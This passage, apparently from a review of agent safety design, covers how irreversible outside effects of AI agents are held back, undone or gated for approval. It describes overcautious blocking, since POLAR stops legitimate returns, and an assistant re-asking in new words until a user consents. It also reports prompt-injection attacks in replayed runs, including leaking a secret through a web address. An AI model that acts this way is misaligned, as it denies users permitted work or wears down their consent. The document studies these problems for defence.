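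AI agents make the output commit problem harder because they may act differently each time they run. Many services guard against repeated requests by recognising duplicates. *ACRFence* (2026) reports experiments in which agents restored from a checkpoint sent requests that differed from their earlier ones, so the services didn't recognise them as duplicates. Suppose the firm's assistant emails the client a bid of £2 million, crashes, and restarts from a checkpoint made before it sent the email. It recalculates the price, gets £1.95 million, and sends that too. The client now has two bids and knows that the firm would accept the lower one.

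*ACRFence* proposes logging irreversible effects. After the agent is restored to an earlier checkpoint, it either repeats the logged action exactly or openly starts a new branch of work. The log must survive the restore, or the agent will lose the record of what outsiders have received.

Other designs hold outgoing effects until a check passes. In *Cordon* (2026), the system queues everything the agent tries to send outside. It releases the queue only if the work fits the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the applicable policy, and the system can still undo the agent's local changes. If the check fails, the system discards the queue and restores the local state. Once a message has left, the system can only record it or compensate for it.

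*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) also holds irreversible effects until the work is settled, but it lets external effects classed as reversible happen earlier and compensates for them where possible if the agent abandons the work. If a designer classes a web post as reversible because the assistant can delete it, the system may publish the bid and delete it only after a rival has read it. A post that never leaves the queue can't leak this way. Mohammadi and colleagues claim to hold back irreversible actions only when the system has classified them correctly.

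*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares several such systems and finds that none removes the need to deal with effects that outside services have already received. *Always-On Agents* (2026) reviewed 435 works and found that only 27 offered any way to roll back. The survey recommends linking each outside effect to the records that justified it. If the firm discovers that someone tampered with its list of approved recipients, it could then find every email the assistant sent because of that list.

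A queue can hold an assistant's emails until its work is finished, but it can't hold the search queries and web page requests the assistant needs to research a tender. These requests can reveal something too. If the assistant looks up past prices for one particular job, the website's owner may guess that the firm is bidding. The system has to check such requests one at a time, while the assistant is still working.

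### Whether a sent email can be undone

A designer has to classify actions to decide which ones to hold, and two papers from 2026 classify the same actions differently. In April, *Revisable by Design* sorted agents' actions into four classes. Reading a file or fetching a web page changes nothing. Creating a file is exactly reversible. Sending an email is compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Settling a payment or deleting the only copy of some data is irreversible.

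The classes that Waghmare and Sufi published in November count the same email as irreversible if it is meant for an outsider. Under their suggested policy, an agent never takes an irreversible action without explicit authorisation. They set three conditions for exact restoration:

1. A version history or a copy made beforehand contains the whole earlier state.
2. Whoever is responsible for the action can already restore that state without anyone else's help.
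3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A private spreadsheet with a version history can meet all three conditions. It fails the second if only an administrator can restore old versions. A published price fails the third, even if the firm has a perfect backup of the page.

The papers disagree partly because they have different purposes. *Revisable by Design* is about users who change their minds while an agent is working, and counts an action as compensated if the result is acceptable under the new instructions. A second email may be enough if the assistant has invited a client to a meeting on Tuesday and the user now prefers Wednesday, but it doesn't make the price secret again if the assistant has sent the bid to a rival. The assistant uses the same tool in both cases, so the designer also has to consider what the message reveals and to whom.

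Cutting back an agent's context, which *Revisable by Design* treats as always possible, can also make a leak harder to handle. If the system removes the part where the assistant sent the bid to the rival, the assistant no longer knows that the rival has it. It may then submit the same price to the client instead of suggesting a new one.

Restoring an earlier state can also destroy other people's work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, someone changed a different paragraph of a file after the agent had edited it. Restoring the old copy erased both changes. A method that merged the versions removed only the agent's edit, but it left the file unchanged when both edits affected the same line. A check that only compares the file with its earlier state would approve the first method, even though that method erased legitimate work.

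### Testing the reversibility classes

Waghmare and Sufi's draft registry puts 115 of its 536 tools in the irreversible class. To estimate the effect of using the classes, the researchers replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on simulated office, banking, travel and customer-service tasks. Some runs contained hidden instructions from an attacker. In 29 of these, the attack succeeded and the researchers could identify the action responsible. They checked whether different rules would have paused that action for approval, and counted how often the same rules would have interrupted harmless runs.

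| Rule | Attack actions stopped for approval, out of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before actions that write or change something | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session guard, with web reading treated as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

The session guard uses both the reversibility classes and what happened earlier in the run. Once an agent has read data, the guard requests confirmation before any action that could send data out, unless every destination is on an approved list. This is simpler than protecting secrets with information-flow labels, because the guard doesn't track who may read each piece of data.

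The guard stops the 11 extra attack actions only because it treats web retrieval as a possible leak. An agent can put a secret in the address of a page it requests, and the website's owner can read it in the server's log. If the guard treats web reading as harmless, as *Revisable by Design* does, it stops only 18 of the 29 actions, no more than the read/write rule.

The guard led to nine more requests in total than the read/write rule, and the increase came from runs on a simulated workplace chat system. In the 21 harmless runs on that system, the number of requests rose from 34 to 47, or 38 per cent. A fall from 28 to 24 in 40 runs on office tasks partly offset this rise. The number was the same under both rules in the 1,112 harmless runs on customer-service tasks.

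The replay shows when each rule would have required approval, but nobody approved or refused anything, and an agent might have tried another route after a refusal. The registry's labels are drafts, and Sufi, a coauthor, was the only person who reviewed them in the study. The replayed tasks used tools that weren't in the registry, so the researchers had to match those tools to classes themselves. They left out 18 successful attacks because they couldn't link each one to a particular action. Even if the 29 attacks they included were a random sample, a rule that stopped all of them could miss up to about one attack in ten, at 95 per cent confidence.

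### Scoring outside effects as zero

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses a score from 0 to 1, instead of classes, to rate how well an action can be undone. For each tool that changes something, a person writes down the action that undoes it and that action's score. An exact inverse can score 1, and one that involves a loss, such as a cancellation fee, scores less. Actions that use something up permanently or have an external side effect score 0.

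Before the agent acts, POLAR looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the action. The sequence gets the score of its weakest step:

score of sequence = min(score of step 1, …, score of step n)

If three steps score 1, 0.86 and 0, the sequence scores 0. An average would give 0.62, which hides the step that nobody can undo. The version that Kang and colleagues tested blocks an action if it can't find a complete sequence or the score is below 0.8.

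This rule is cautious about secrets, but it also blocks ordinary transactions. In simulated retail tasks, POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may legitimately request. With one model, gpt-oss-120B, the average task score fell from 0.455 without POLAR to 0.213 with it. For Canonaco and colleagues' shopping agent, returning an item is part of undoing a purchase, so a rule like this can stop an agent from correcting a mistake as well as from making one. A score of zero also doesn't distinguish returning a pair of shoes from leaking a medical record.

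POLAR improved the average score in 8 of 18 combinations of six models and three kinds of task, with the largest gains on airline bookings with weaker models. However, the scores measure how well agents completed their tasks, not how much harm the system prevented. In a separate test of one model on airline tasks, a version that blocked nearly every change gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. Searching for a way to undo each action may therefore have added little beyond the effect of refusing more often.

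### Drafts, delays and small audiences

A designer can keep a message reversible for longer instead of blocking it. The assistant can write a draft that only a person can send, or the system can hold each message for ten minutes so that someone can cancel it.

If nobody acts, a draft stays unsent, but a delayed message goes out. A draft is therefore safer for a bid or a medical record. For a warning that a patient's monitor alarm is off, a delay is safer than a draft, and sending it immediately may be safer still.

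A delay helps only if someone is likely to notice a mistake before the delay ends. Suppose someone watching the queue has a 10 per cent chance each minute of noticing a mistaken message. She has a 65 per cent chance of cancelling it in time with a ten-minute delay, and a 96 per cent chance with a thirty-minute delay. If nobody watches the queue, even a week's delay achieves nothing. Some mistakes take too long to discover, as the intrusion into the Medicare portal did.

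A draft must also be private. If the assistant writes it in a document that the client can open, or if saving it sends an automatic notification, the disclosure has already begun. A verifier can test for privacy by checking noninterference, which means that outsiders see the same things whatever the unsent draft contains. The draft must then survive until someone reviews it. Waghmare and Sufi found that unsaved text in a rich-text editor disappeared when the browser tab closed, and reopening the tab didn't restore it in Chromium, Firefox or Safari.

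An assistant can show material meant for many people to a few of them first. If one of them reports a problem, the assistant can withhold the material from the rest, though it can't undo what the early readers learned. Suppose a repair guide accidentally explains how to defeat a lock, and each early reader has a 2 per cent chance of noticing. The chance that at least one notices is 64 per cent with 50 readers and 95 per cent with 150.

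But early readers may also pass the guide on. If each has a 1 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that it spreads beyond the group is 39 per cent with 50 readers and 78 per cent with 150. So the first readers should be people who are good at spotting such problems and can be trusted to keep the guide private, rather than a random sample of the eventual audience.

In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, a text-generating model it feared people would misuse, in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest. In August, before OpenAI had released the largest version, two computer science graduates published their own model of that size. A staged release gives people time to look for misuse, but someone else can shorten that time by publishing an equivalent model.

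Starting with a small audience is also useful for messages that may change opinions. A designer can measure how much the first hundred people's beliefs change, and whether they change back, before the assistant talks to a million. The test should include groups of friends, because a changed belief may last longer among people who confirm it to each other.

### When people stop reading the requests

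A gate that asks for approval protects a secret only if someone reads the request. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, the agent had completed its task in 770 of the harmless runs. With the session guard, only 119 of these would have finished without an approval request, so the guard would have interrupted the user in about 85 per cent of them.

People who receive many needless requests may start approving them without reading, a problem called approval fatigue. Similarly, hospital staff may respond more slowly to monitors when most alarms are false. The habit is understandable, because if one request in a thousand would leak something, someone who approves everything unread makes the right decision 99.9 per cent of the time.

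The replay's figures can illustrate the effect, although the study didn't measure how people respond. Suppose a user has time to read 500 requests properly over the harmless runs in the table and approves the rest unread. Assume that attacks are rare enough to add almost nothing to the number of requests, that she can't tell in advance which requests matter, and that she recognises an attack whenever she reads the request for it. With the high-severity rule, she would read 46 per cent of the requests and catch about 4 of the 29 attack actions. With the session guard, she would read 26 per cent and catch about 8.

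The session guard still does better, but about 21 of the 29 attacks get through even though it pauses all of them for approval. If the larger number of requests led her to read only 14 per cent of them, the guard's advantage would disappear.

Backing up files doesn't necessarily reduce the number of requests much. When Waghmare and Sufi assumed that the system saved a private copy before eligible file changes, the number of requests in harmless runs fell only from 1,904 to 1,903. A list of approved recipients could help more if an agent keeps contacting the same few people, though the list must also limit what the agent may send them. If the specification already forbids an action, such as sending the bid to a rival, the system should refuse it without asking, because a tired employee might approve it.

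The wording of an approval request matters too. "Allow the assistant to send an email?" gives the user almost nothing to judge. A request that shows the price, the recipient and the fact that the firm has never written to that address gives her a reason to stop the email.

The system also has to match each approval to the right action. Kang and colleagues built an option that treats a word of agreement in the user's recent messages as consent, but they haven't validated it. Under such a rule, a "yes" to one question might count as consent to a different disclosure. A refusal should also apply to later attempts to send the same information. If a user wrongly approves a harmful request 2 per cent of the time, and the assistant can ask twenty times in different words, there is a 33 per cent chance that she approves it at least once.

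Asking for approval can disclose a secret. If a clinic's assistant asks a receptionist to approve an email that contains a diagnosis, the receptionist learns the diagnosis even if she refuses. The system should send the request only to someone who is allowed to know the diagnosis. In a small clinic that may be one doctor, who would then have to read every request.
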